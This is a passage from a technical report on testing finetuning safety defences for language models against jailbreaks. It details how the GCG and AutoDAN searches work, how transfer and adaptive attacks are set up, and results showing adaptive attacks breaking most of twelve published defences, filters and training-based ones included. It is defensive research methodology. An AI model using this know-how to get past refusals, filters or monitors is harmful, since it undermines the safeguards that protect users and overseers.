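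At the start of each generation, AutoDAN combines each prompt with the harmful request, runs the model, and computes the loss L given above. The fitness S of a prompt is −L. The fittest 10% go into the next generation unchanged, so the best prompt is never lost. AutoDAN fills the remaining places by drawing parents at random, with probabilities proportional to e^S. Because S is the logarithm of the target's probability, e^S is that probability, so a prompt that makes the target twice as probable is twice as likely to become a parent.

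The parents then go through crossover in pairs. Each pair has a 50% chance of exchanging sentences at up to five break points. Each resulting prompt has a 1% chance of going back to GPT-4 for rewording, and this low rate keeps the cost of GPT-4 down.

The full version of the attack, AutoDAN-HGA, runs five rounds of word changes before each exchange of sentences. It scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then averages that with the word's score from the previous round to smooth out chance variation. High-scoring words then tend to replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. A simpler version, AutoDAN-GA, skips the word changes. On Llama-2-7b-chat without a system prompt, AutoDAN-GA had a success rate of 56.2%, compared with 60.8% for AutoDAN-HGA.

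The search ends after 100 iterations, or earlier if the model's response contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. An off-topic answer without a refusal phrase therefore also ends the search. A stricter judge will then count the attack as failed, though a longer run might have succeeded. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of early stopping for GCG.

### Other attacks named AutoDAN

Zhu and colleagues published a different attack, also called AutoDAN, in October 2023. It has no population or crossover and is closer to GCG than to the other AutoDAN. It uses gradients to write a suffix one token at a time from left to right, choosing each token both for its effect on the target and for how naturally it continues the text.

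AutoDAN-Turbo is a later attack by some of the same researchers as Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, but it uses a different method. Language models generate jailbreak strategies, try them on the tested model, and store the successful ones for reuse. The attack needs only the tested model's responses. Ham and colleagues measured Llama Guard 3's low score on AutoDAN-Turbo prompts, so the score is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect prompts from AutoDAN's genetic algorithm.

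When a paper reports only "AutoDAN", its reference list or code is often the quickest way to tell which of the two 2023 methods it means. From here on, AutoDAN means the attack by Liu and colleagues.

### How they compare as test instruments

Liu and colleagues ran both attacks on all 520 AdvBench requests, giving GCG up to 1,000 steps instead of the usual 500. The figures below are for Llama-2-7b-chat, except for the running time, for which Liu and colleagues don't name the model.

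| | GCG | AutoDAN-HGA |
|---|---|---|
| Needs from the tested model | gradients, so the weights | probabilities of the target tokens |
| Starting point | placeholder suffix | hand-written jailbreak |
| Added text | 20 tokens, usually gibberish | several readable sentences |
| Success rate, refusal phrases | 45.4% | 60.8% |
| Success rate, GPT-4 as judge | 43.1% | 65.6% |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 1,028 | 54 |
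| Average time per request on an A100 | 922 seconds | 715 seconds |

AutoDAN doesn't use gradients, but it needs the probability that the model will produce a phrase chosen by the user. Few services report this, so evaluators usually run AutoDAN on a model whose weights they have.

The reported times are hard to compare. If the 922 seconds are for Llama-2, they seem inconsistent with Zhao and colleagues' 9.2 seconds per step. More than half of the GCG attacks on Llama-2 failed and presumably ran for all 1,000 steps, which at that speed would take over two and a half hours each. Zhao and colleagues report 238 seconds for AutoDAN-HGA, probably also per request, which is a third of Liu and colleagues' figure. Implementations evidently differ greatly in speed, so an evaluator should time a few requests before planning a full test.

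A step means something different in each attack, so counting steps doesn't solve the problem. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 jailbreaks in *JailbreakRadar* and allowed most of the automatic ones 50 modifications per request. They gave GCG 500 steps instead, because they judged this to be comparable effort.

Readability matters if the tested system filters its input. Liu and colleagues added a filter based on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2. Gibberish has high perplexity, and the filter rejects any input with a higher perplexity than ordinary AdvBench requests. GCG's success rate fell from 97.1% to 39.2% on Vicuna and from 45.4% to zero on Llama-2, while AutoDAN's did not change on either model. A finetuning defence is supposed to protect the model's own refusals, so an evaluator measuring those refusals should turn such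 filters off. The filter would have made Llama-2 appear immune to GCG without changing its weights.

AutoDAN's main weakness as a test is its dependence on the seed. On Llama-2, Liu and colleagues' seed alone succeeded on only 2.3% of requests. A basic version of their genetic algorithm succeeded on 27.3% when it started from a plain instruction and 41.5% when it started from the seed. Adding GPT-4's rewording and the word scores raised the rate to 60.8%. If a defence's safety data contain DAN-style prompts, the model may have learned to recognise that style without refusing more reliably in general. Liu and colleagues also report that AutoDAN does poorly on Llama-2 with a strong system prompt.

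### When an attack fails for technical reasons

Published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7b-chat with AdvBench requests range from 32% (Xu and colleagues) to 69% (Zhao and colleagues). The number of steps doesn't explain the range, since Liu and colleagues allowed twice the usual number and got 45%. System prompts, judges and implementations all differed. A low success rate in a new test may therefore be due mostly to the set-up rather than the model's refusals.

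GCG fits the suffix to the exact tokens around it, so if the evaluator optimises the suffix with one chat template and tests it with another, the loss from the search no longer applies to the input the model receives. This mistake is easy to make, especially with finetuned models, because the task data often have a different format from the one used in alignment.

The template may also affect refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple classifier can detect harmful text from a model's hidden states far better at the tokens that open the assistant's turn than at the tokens of the answer. A test that omits those opening tokens could make a model look less safe than it is in normal use, although the paper did not test this.

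Tokenisation can also make a GCG run fail. GCG searches over token IDs, but a user sends text. When the finished suffix is converted to text and back, the tokeniser may split the characters differently, and the model then receives a sequence that GCG never evaluated. AutoDAN edits text directly, so it largely avoids this problem.

A search can also end too early. If it fails while the loss is still falling at the last step, we learn only that 500 steps were not enough. This is more likely to happen on a defended model because its loss starts higher.

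Saving the final loss and the first tokens of each response helps distinguish these cases. If the loss is low but the response opens with a refusal, the tested input probably differs from the optimised one. If the loss stayed high, the search failed, either because the model is robust or the run was too short. A response that opens with the target and then turns into a refusal is evidence that the defence works.

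Running the same code on a model known to be vulnerable also helps catch mistakes. On Vicuna-7B, GCG had a success rate of 99% in Zou and colleagues' tests, 97% in Liu and colleagues' and 87% in Chu and colleagues'. An evaluator who gets 40% on that model should look for a mistake before testing any defence.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so the text immediately after the prompt is not the answer. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, ran GCG on small models that they had trained to reason about safety. They considered it infeasible to target the final answer because of the computing time and the size of the search space. Ordinary GCG evaluates each candidate with one forward pass. Measuring a candidate's effect on the final answer would first require generating the reasoning, which averaged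 about 290 to 460 tokens on one set of harmful requests. Evaluating 256,000 candidates this way would take at least 74 million generated tokens per request.

Kim and colleagues therefore placed the target right after the marker that opens the reasoning, so that a harmful answer would replace the reasoning. This often broke the output format. Some responses contained a harmful answer where the reasoning should have been, followed by a safe answer. Others opened with the target and then refused, or kept reasoning without finishing or mentioning anything harmful. In their main model, trained with reinforcement learning, only 69% of responses under GCG had the marker that ends the reasoning, compared with nearly all responses under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request.

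When a model's output includes its reasoning, the success rate depends on which part the judge reads. Kim and colleagues gave the judge only the text after the marker that ends the reasoning, or the whole output if there was no marker. This rule counts a harmful answer in the reasoning followed by a safe final answer as a success for the defence, which is reasonable if users never see the reasoning but too generous if they do. Under this rule, their figures imply that GCG succeeded on about 10% of requests for the main model and 18% for one trained on example reasoning.

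The format also affected comparisons between models. Under GCG, the model trained on example reasoning was safer than one trained with reinforcement learning but without reasoning, while under PAIR the order was reversed. Kim and colleagues suggest that the reasoning model benefited from a second chance to answer safely. They also expect GCG would do better with more computing time or a better target, so 10% is not an upper limit. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which tested GCG on models of up to 20 billion parameters, warns that attackers can exploit reasoning too, especially in coding tasks, where harmful intent is harder to detect.

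### Why these two, and what evaluators add

GCG became standard because it was the first automatic search that reliably jailbroke aligned chat models, and because Zou and colleagues released it with code and a set of requests. Many later suffix attacks build on it. Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN with the same requests and objective, using GCG as their baseline, so anyone who had set up a GCG test could easily add AutoDAN. The two attacks also complement each other, since GCG produces gibberish and AutoDAN produces readable text. Researchers still use the original settings. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026), for example, runs GCG with 512 candidates and 500 steps.

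GCG and AutoDAN are more similar than they look, because both search for a prompt that makes the model open its response with an agreement. A defence that protects only the first few tokens could do well against both and still fail against an attack that leads the model to harmful content without such an opening. Kim and colleagues added PAIR and PAP, which rewrites requests as attempts at persuasion. Qi and colleagues added forced openings and changes to the sampling settings. Neither of these needs a prompt search, so they take little compute and can't fail because a search was too short.

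Some of the newer attacks are also stronger. On the five open models that Chu and colleagues tested, the average success rate was 57% for GCG, 70% for AutoDAN and 85% for LAA, a random search that starts from a hand-written prompt. Models answer their test questions more readily than AdvBench requests. Llama-3-8B answered 39% of the test questions without any attack, which accounts for most of the 51% it answered under GCG and the 52% under AutoDAN.

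Chu and colleagues suggest giving attacks like AutoDAN and LAA lower priority in future research, because their prompts resemble one another and defences can easily detect them. One prompt classifier reduced LAA's success rate to zero. Their argument is a good one when the tested system includes such a classifier, but both attacks remain useful for testing a finetuning defence on its own, because it doesn't screen prompts.

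## What the attacker can see: white-box and black-box tests

GCG and AutoDAN both need information that most users of a finetuned model never see. An evaluator who trained the model has that information and can either use all of it (a white-box test) or imitate an outsider who lacks it (a black-box test). Papers may report either one as a test against GCG, even though the two tests are different.

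### Three levels of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a tested model. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can observe the model's internal states and compute gradients. With black-box access including token probabilities, the attacker can only send prompts, but sees the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. With text-only access, the attacker sees only the finished response.

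GCG needs white-box access to compute gradients. AutoDAN could in principle run with token probabilities alone, but a service may report them only for the few tokens the model considers most likely. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI narrowed this access. Around September 2023, the company stopped reporting probabilities for text supplied by the user, and in March 2024 it closed a common workaround. In May 2024, attackers could still infer these probabilities, but at a much higher cost.

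Papers use these labels inconsistently. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) call AutoDAN "gray-box" when they describe the code of *AISafetyLab*, their toolkit of attacks and defences, but white-box when they review earlier work. They also call LAA gray-box because it needs token probabilities, while Chu and colleagues list it as usable with black-box access. A report should therefore state exactly what information the attack received from the tested model.

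Hardware can limit access too. DeepSeek-V3's weights are public, but Chu and colleagues treated it as a closed model because they lacked the computing resources to run it. They have no GCG or AutoDAN results for it.

### Why "black-box GCG" usually means transfer

GCG needs gradients, so a "black-box GCG" result nearly always comes from a transfer attack. The evaluator runs the search on a surrogate model and sends the finished prompts to the tested model unchanged. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) calls this setting "no-box" because the attacker gets no feedback from the tested model while preparing the prompts. A real user with text-only access can do more, since they can read a refusal and try again.

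One exception is a GCG variant by Hayase and colleagues, which uses another model to shortlist candidate prompts but scores them with the tested model's own token probabilities. They tested whether it could make a model produce an exact harmful string, which is harder than an ordinary jailbreak. Prompts optimised on Vicuna-13B and transferred to Vicuna-7B never succeeded, while the variant, using the same two models, succeeded on 38.8% of the strings. A paper could report either result as "black-box GCG", although only the first is a transfer result.

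A transferred prompt usually succeeds only if the search found something that works on the surrogate and that also works on the tested model. Tan and colleagues count only prompts that do both:

TSR = (1 / N) · Σᵢ J(surrogate's response to xᵢ) · J(tested model's response to xᵢ)

TSR is the transfer success rate, N is the number of prompts, and J is the judge's label, as in the harmful score. Dividing TSR by the attack success rate on the surrogate gives the share of prompts that work on the surrogate and also work on the target. If 34% of prompts work on the surrogate and 12% work on both models, that share is about 35%. Prompts that fail on the surrogate provide no evidence about transfer because they had no success to transfer.

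TSR leaves out prompts that fail on the surrogate but work on the tested model. These prompts can matter after finetuning, because a model with weakened refusals may answer a prompt that its parent model refused. The evaluator should also report the plain success rate on the tested model.

### Choosing the surrogate

The most realistic surrogate is often the tested model's parent, meaning the public aligned model it was finetuned from. It represents an outsider who knows where the model came from, which is not hard to find out. Tan and colleagues note that companies such as Replit and Phind have said publicly which open models they built on, and they cite research that identified a model's parent from its responses with over 90% accuracy.

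Another possible surrogate is an SFT version of the tested model, trained on the same task without the defence. Few outsiders could build one, because they would need the task data. Researchers can still use it in a controlled experiment to test whether a defence blocks prompts that work on an undefended model.

This comparison is unfair if the evaluator optimises prompts on the SFT model and then sends them to both the SFT and the defended model, because the SFT model faces a white-box attack while the defended model faces only a transfer attack. The defended model will probably look safer even if the defence does nothing. It is fairer to train a second SFT model with a different random seed, optimise the prompts on that model, and send them to both models in the comparison.

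Testing with an unrelated surrogate simulates an attacker who doesn't know the model's origin, or who reuses prompts that others prepared for different models. This test is the easiest to run, but its failed attacks are the hardest to interpret. Hayase and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues' results, in which prompts prepared on Vicuna models succeeded on 66% of requests for Bard and 46% for GPT-4 but only 2% for Claude. They conclude that Vicuna is a poor surrogate for Claude. Claude may also have been better at refusing, and we can't separate the two explanations from the success rates alone.

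### How much the choice matters

Tan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether jailbreaks transfer from a parent model to its finetuned versions. They finetuned eight aligned chat models, with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, on each of five benign datasets: two of general instructions, two of code and one of maths. They ran GCG and AutoDAN directly on the finetuned models, and separately tested those models with prompts optimised on the parent. For GCG, they also used prompts optimised jointly on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. The table gives success rates in percent for 100 AdvBench requests, averaged over the five finetuned versions of each parent.

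| Parent | GCG, direct | GCG, from parent | GCG, from Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN, direct | AutoDAN, from parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4 | 24.4 | 40.2 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 47.0 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8 | 17.2 | 19.0 | 100.0 | 78.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4 | 17.8 | 9.0 | 82.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 89.4 | 60.6 |
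| Gemma-7B | 65.0 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 53.6 | 28.2 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2 | 39.6 | 21.8 | 87.4 | 50.4 |
| Average | 49.8 | 21.9 | 13.1 | 60.3 | 37.3 |

Direct attacks on the parent models succeeded at average rates of 48% for GCG and 59.5% for AutoDAN, almost the same as direct attacks on the finetuned models. Finetuning had therefore hardly changed how vulnerable the models were. An evaluator with only the transferred GCG prompts would have seen the success rate fall from 48% on the parents to 22% on the finetuned models, and might have concluded that finetuning had made them safer. The true drop is somewhat smaller, because TSR excludes prompts that worked only on the finetuned model.

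If the tests on the parents used the same 100 requests, about 46% of the working GCG prompts transferred, compared with 63% for AutoDAN. Chu and colleagues also found that attacks of AutoDAN's type transfer well. AutoDAN's readable text probably depends less on the details of one model than GCG's fitted tokens do. A transfer test can therefore make AutoDAN look stronger relative to GCG than a direct test would. On the finetuned versions of Gemma-7B, GCG did better than AutoDAN in the direct test but worse in the transfer test.

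The joint surrogate did best on the finetuned versions of Llama-2-7B, where it beat using the parent alone as the surrogate. Tan and colleagues list this attack among those that need no knowledge of the parent, but in this case the parent was one of the two surrogates. The success rate was only 0.6% on the finetuned versions of Llama-2-13B, so being from the same model family is evidently not enough. Hayase and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used one size of Vicuna to guide a search on another. The 13B model guided the search well on the 33B model, but the 7B and 13B models worked poorly as guides for each other.

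The parent is usually the better surrogate, but on the versions of DeepSeek-7B the joint surrogate did slightly better. There is less evidence on using one finetuned model as a surrogate for another. Tan and colleagues, using their own attack, found moderate transfer between versions of Llama-2-7B finetuned on different tasks. This suggests that an SFT surrogate can work even without the exact task data.

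All these models were finetuned mildly, for one epoch at a low learning rate, and still refused nearly all plain AdvBench requests. Heavier finetuning could reduce transfer by moving the model further from its parent, or increase it by weakening refusals. We can't tell from these results which effect would be larger.

### Why low transfer is weak evidence of safety

A transferred prompt can fail because the tested model refuses more reliably, or because it processes the prompt differently from the surrogate. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied how much the second reason matters in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open models from three families and sampled ten responses to each prompt. They measured a prompt's strength on the source model by its average StrongREJECT score, and counted it as successful on the target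 model if at least one response scored 0.5 or higher.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each one, the 100 other prompts with the closest hidden states in each model. They then divided the number of neighbour pairs found in both models by the number found in either. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer varied widely between dissimilar models but was never weak between highly similar ones. Training a source model to be more similar to the target improved transfer, so similarity seems to help cause transfer as well as predict it.

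The study's main test used a fixed collection of jailbreaks and measured how well strength predicts success, rather than the success rate itself. We therefore can't use the results to predict how far a particular GCG success rate should fall after finetuning. They do show that an evaluator needs to consider the distance between the models before attributing a low transfer rate to a defence.

A defence by Tan and colleagues illustrates the problem clearly. Before finetuning, the defender secretly reorders and rescales the parent's weights without changing any of its outputs. This adds no safety training. After finetuning, however, prompts transferred from Tan and colleagues' own attack succeeded 18.2% of the time instead of 69.6% on Llama-2-7B, and 31.2% instead of 89.0% on DeepSeek-7B. Presumably the rescaling changes how finetuning proceeds, so the finished model is less like the public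 parent. This can help against outsiders, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the protected weights could in principle get around it.

Safety-preserving finetuning can increase or decrease the distance between a model and its parent as a side effect. If a method changes the hidden states more than SFT does, jailbreaks found on the parent may fail even though refusals are no stronger. A method that keeps the model close to its parent may preserve refusals well but also let more of the parent's jailbreaks through. A transfer test that uses the parent as the surrogate could therefore rank the safer method second.

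Low transfer with standard GCG also doesn't rule out stronger attacks by outsiders. Tan and colleagues designed an attack to transfer from a parent model to its finetuned versions. Its average success rates on the finetuned versions of the eight models ranged from 62.6% to 89.0%, and it beat direct GCG on all eight without access to the finetuned models.

### The control for a transfer test

The evaluator can rule out some of these explanations by sending the same prompts to the surrogate, the SFT version and the defended version. If the surrogate is itself an SFT model, the SFT version should be a separately trained model.

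| Success on surrogate | Success on SFT version | Success on defended version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The search failed, or the set-up contains a mistake |
| High | Low | Low | The prompts don't survive ordinary finetuning, so the test can't assess the defence |
| High | High | Low | The defence blocks these prompts, through stronger refusals or greater distance |
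| High | Low | High | The defence kept the model closer to the surrogate, or weakened its refusals |
| High | High | High | The defence doesn't stop these prompts |

Only a direct attack on the defended model can show whether a low transfer rate comes from stronger refusals or from greater distance between the models. If direct GCG succeeds about as often on the defended model as on the SFT version, the low transfer rate was probably due to distance. If it succeeds much less often at the same attack budget, the defence has made the search harder, which is better evidence of stronger refusals.

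The control is less precise when fewer prompts work on the surrogate. If 34 of 100 prompts work on the surrogate and 12 of those also work on the tested model, the transfer rate is 35%, with a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The evaluator should check how many prompts work on the surrogate before using them to compare defences. Because all three models receive the same prompts, the evaluator can also compare results prompt by prompt, which is more precise than comparing three separate percentages.

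### Matching the test to a real attacker

An end user of a hosted finetuned model, such as a pupil using the school chatbot that Qi and colleagues imagined, can usually only send prompts and read the responses. A realistic test combines prompts optimised on the public parent model with an attack that revises its prompts based on the responses, such as PAIR. Testing with transferred prompts alone would underestimate this attacker, who can keep rewording a request after each refusal.

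A customer of a finetuning service knows the task data and may receive some token probabilities. If the service finetunes an open model, the customer can train a surrogate by applying supervised finetuning (SFT) to their own copy. If the service finetunes the vendor's closed model, the customer has to use an unrelated model as the surrogate. A test that attacks the model only through prompts doesn't cover the risk that the customer puts harmful examples in the training data.

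An attacker with the released weights can run GCG and AutoDAN directly but hardly needs to, because a little harmful finetuning removes many of the model's refusals. Resistance to white-box jailbreaks therefore offers little protection against someone willing to finetune the model again. White-box tests are useful mainly because they give the search accurate information about the tested model, so a poor surrogate can't be the reason an attack fails.

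However, white-box access doesn't guarantee the strongest attack. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. An attacker with the weights can use those methods too, so direct GCG's success rate is not an upper limit for this attacker either.

### What each result supports

A high success rate shows that the model is vulnerable, whichever surrogate the evaluator used, but what a low rate shows depends on the test.

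| Test | Claim that a low success rate supports |
|---|---|
| GCG or AutoDAN directly on the defended model | This search rarely finds a working prompt within the attack budget, even with the access it needs |
| PAIR or another text-only attack on the defended model | A user with the same number of queries rarely succeeds with this attack |
| Prompts from the public parent | An outsider who knows the parent rarely succeeds by reusing prompts optimised on it |
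| Prompts from a separate SFT model | Prompts fitted to a similar undefended model rarely work on the defended one |
| Prompts from an unrelated model | Prompts prepared without knowledge of the model's origin rarely work |

The claims about transferred prompts also require that the prompts worked on the surrogate. To credit the defence, the evaluator must show that they also worked on the SFT version.

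Only the direct test supports a claim that the defended model resists GCG or AutoDAN. Researchers who propose a finetuning defence normally have the weights, so they can run it. If a full GCG run on every request would take too long, attacking a random sample of requests directly gives better evidence for that claim than testing transferred prompts on all of them.

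## What makes an attack adaptive

Attacking the defended model directly avoids the problem of a poor surrogate, but the search may still be badly suited to the defence, so security researchers ask for adaptive attacks. Papers on language models use "adaptive" in at least three ways, and readers need to know which one a paper means.

### Three meanings of one word

Zhang and colleagues present their jailbreak results for SPF as a test of robustness to "adaptive jailbreak", a term their main text doesn't define. GCG and AutoDAN are adaptive in the sense that they fit a new prompt to each request. However, the same results include plain harmful requests and unoptimised role-play prompts, which don't adapt to anything. All the attacks come from papers older than SPF, so nobody designed them to target SPF.

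In computer security, an adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or changes to counter a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues use the word this way and also expect the attacker to spend considerable resources.

Wu and colleagues use "adaptive" to describe an attack that finetunes the model further. Their attacker takes a model finetuned with SAP and trains it again with part of SAP's procedure reversed. The attacker knows the defence, as in the security meaning of the term, but changes the model's weights rather than the prompts.

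Running GCG directly on a finetuned model is a borderline case of an adaptive attack. A finetuning defence is stored in the weights, and GCG computes its gradients from those weights, so the search automatically responds to the defence. It wouldn't respond to a separate filter in front of the model. But testers usually keep the suffix length and number of steps that Zou and colleagues chose for ordinary chat models in 2023, so "direct GCG with default settings" is a more accurate name than "adaptive attack". From here on, this report uses "adaptive" in the security sense.

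### The attacker moves last

The assumption that the attacker knows the defence goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Knowing the defence is different from having access to the model, since a user who can only send prompts and read responses may still have read the paper that describes the finetuning method.

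The order of moves also favours the attacker. A developer has to choose a defence before releasing the model, and the attacker can study it and choose an attack afterwards. The defence has to withstand every attack the attacker can afford, so the relevant quantity is

worst-case ASR = max over attacks a within the budget of ASR(a)

The worst-case success rate is the maximum over a set of attacks that includes GCG. GCG's success rate is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, apart from sampling and judge errors, but we can't tell from a low rate how much higher the worst case is.

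Nasr and colleagues deliberately give the attacker a lot of compute, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. They think a defence that can be broken by a cluster of GPUs running for 24 hours doesn't provide real security. This standard is strict, and a finetuning service might still be glad of a defence that turns a five-minute jailbreak into a day's work. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But a developer who only wants to make attacks harder should say so, and measure how much harder they become.

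Researchers learned this from work on image classifiers. They kept publishing defences at leading conferences, and others kept breaking them with variants of simple existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues think tests of language models are now worse in this respect than tests of image classifiers were a decade ago.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although most had near-zero rates in their original papers.

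| What the defence does | Defence | Success rate of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | 95% or more |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters what goes in or out | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90–94% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | above 80% |
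| | MELON | 95% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an email.

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested each defence with the attacks that seemed most likely to work, chosen from four kinds. Three are automatic and repeatedly propose prompts, score them, keep the best and update the search. The gradient attack is GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model is given a description of the defence, writes a prompt, receives the response and its score, and tries again, up to five times per session. Training then rewards it for prompts that scored well. The search attack is a genetic algorithm like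 AutoDAN's, except that a language model rewrites earlier attempts using feedback, for up to 800 queries. The fourth kind used human attackers, over 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Of the 12 defences, MELON best shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. It runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. The search attack succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON, and in 95% when the attacker knew the paper and the code. Knowing the defence clearly helped, but persistent search with feedback from the defended system was enough to succeed in most cases.

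People did better than the search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favors the participants, since up to a few hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had one run. The best single participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, much closer to the search's rate.

### More attempts, more judge errors

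These rates are based on many attempts per scenario, so they aren't comparable with a harmful score based on one response per request. The median successful search needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and an attack gets 50 harmless responses to one request. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The probability can be higher in practice, because a search guided by the judge's score tends to find responses the judge gets wrong. In Nasr and colleagues' test of StruQ, where the aim was to make the model print a certain phrase, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times. This exploited language models' tendency to echo repeated text and gave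 no information about StruQ.

They therefore checked the successful attacks by hand, and anyone who runs an adaptive attack should do the same.

### How far the doubts about GCG go

Nasr and colleagues distrust gradient attacks on language models because a small change in wording can shift the model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways, and because the attacks need a lot of tuning. Their experiments offer little evidence for or against this. They ran GCG on only one of the 12 defences, RPO, where it succeeded on 96% of requests, nearly as many as the reinforcement-learning attack. RPO adds text to the prompt and doesn't change the weights, so we can't infer from this result how well GCG works on a model trained to resist attacks.

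### What carries over to finetuning defences

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the three defences that involve training. Circuit Breakers is the closest to safety-preserving finetuning, because it is a jailbreak defence stored in the weights. But all three try to add resistance to a model rather than keep its refusals intact while it learns maths or summarisation, so the results don't directly test SPF, SaLoRA or SAP.

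The likely reason for the failures may not apply to the three finetuning defences either. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't prepare a model for new ones. The three defences don't train on jailbreaks at all, so they can't overfit to them in this way. But a low success rate for fixed attacks still doesn't show that a defence will withstand adaptive ones. Against MetaSecAlign, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

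Adaptive attacks also create a difficulty specific to safety-preserving finetuning, which is only meant to keep the refusals the aligned model already had. If an adaptive attack succeeds on nearly every request with the aligned model, it will probably do so with the SFT and defended versions too, and comparing them won't show whether the defence preserved anything.

An attack can reach similar final success rates on two models but need more effort on one of them. The MetaSecAlign model in these tests is a finetuned Llama-3.3 70B. The search succeeded in 100% of scenarios on the original model and 96% on the finetuned one, but the median successful attack took 14 queries on the original and 37 on the finetuned model. For a finetuning defence, plotting the success rate against the number of queries for all three models is therefore better than reporting only the final success rates.

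### When the default budget is too small

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, removed the need for a judge by defining a response as unsafe if it contained the word "purple" and safe otherwise. They then trained three 7B models to avoid the word with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On ordinary questions about purple things, the trained models avoided the word every time. With GCG suffixes, they used it in at least 96.5% of responses.

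GCG had to work much harder to achieve this. These are the settings that succeeded on one of the models, an instruction-tuned Llama-7B:

| Version of the model | Suffix length | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 20 tokens | 100 |
| Trained to avoid the word | at least 100 tokens | more than 500 |
| Trained again on GCG suffixes | 300 tokens | 2,300 |

The usual GCG test optimizes a 20-token suffix for 500 steps. It would probably have found no jailbreak on either of the trained versions, and the evaluator would have reported that the model was robust.

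In the second round of training, Kim and colleagues trained the models on ten GCG suffixes and then tested them with ten new ones, which came from a search on the models as they were before this round. None of the new suffixes worked, but this did not show that the training would generalise to suffixes found using the retrained models. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search on the retrained models, the share of responses without the word fell from 100% to 8.7% for the Llama model and 0% for Vicuna. Llama-2-chat resisted the new search at first, but its share fell to 7.7% after a change to the prompt format used in the search.

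Avoiding one word is an artificial task, and the models are small ones from 2023, so we can't infer from this study how many steps GCG needs against a model finetuned with SPF or SAP. But the results do show that 500 steps is a convention, and that a defence can raise the number of steps needed above 500 without making the model safe from an attacker who runs more.

The information an attacker has can matter as much as the number of steps the attack runs. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* that giving attackers access to checkpoints saved during training raised attack success on defended models from near zero to as high as 96%.

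### Reversing the defence by more finetuning

SAP disturbs the model's hidden states during training so that moving in a harmful direction reduces task performance more than it otherwise would. In the adaptive test by Wu and colleagues, the attacker continues to finetune the finished model with the sign of this disturbance reversed, which makes the model more likely to move in the harmful direction. The SFT model's harmful score reached about 60% by epoch 5, while the SAP model's rose from below 24% to 27.6% after 10 epochs.

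The attack does damage, since ordinary SFT on the same Alpaca data gave harmful scores of only 33% to 41% in the main experiments. But the SAP result is almost too good. Its score of 27.6% is lower than the 30.9% to 34.3% that the three main models had before any finetuning, so the model looked safer than the originals even after an attack meant to destroy refusals.

One explanation is that SAP makes refusals very hard to remove, and another is that the attack is weak. The finished model doesn't contain SAP's disturbance, so reversing the sign doesn't undo anything stored in the weights. An attacker who controls the training also has no reason to follow SAP's procedure when they could finetune on harmful answers instead. Wu and colleagues tried this on AdvBench, and by the end of that longer run SAP lowered the harmful score by only about 5%. The second explanation therefore seems at least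 partly right, and an attack designed around a defence can be weaker than a simpler one that ignores it.

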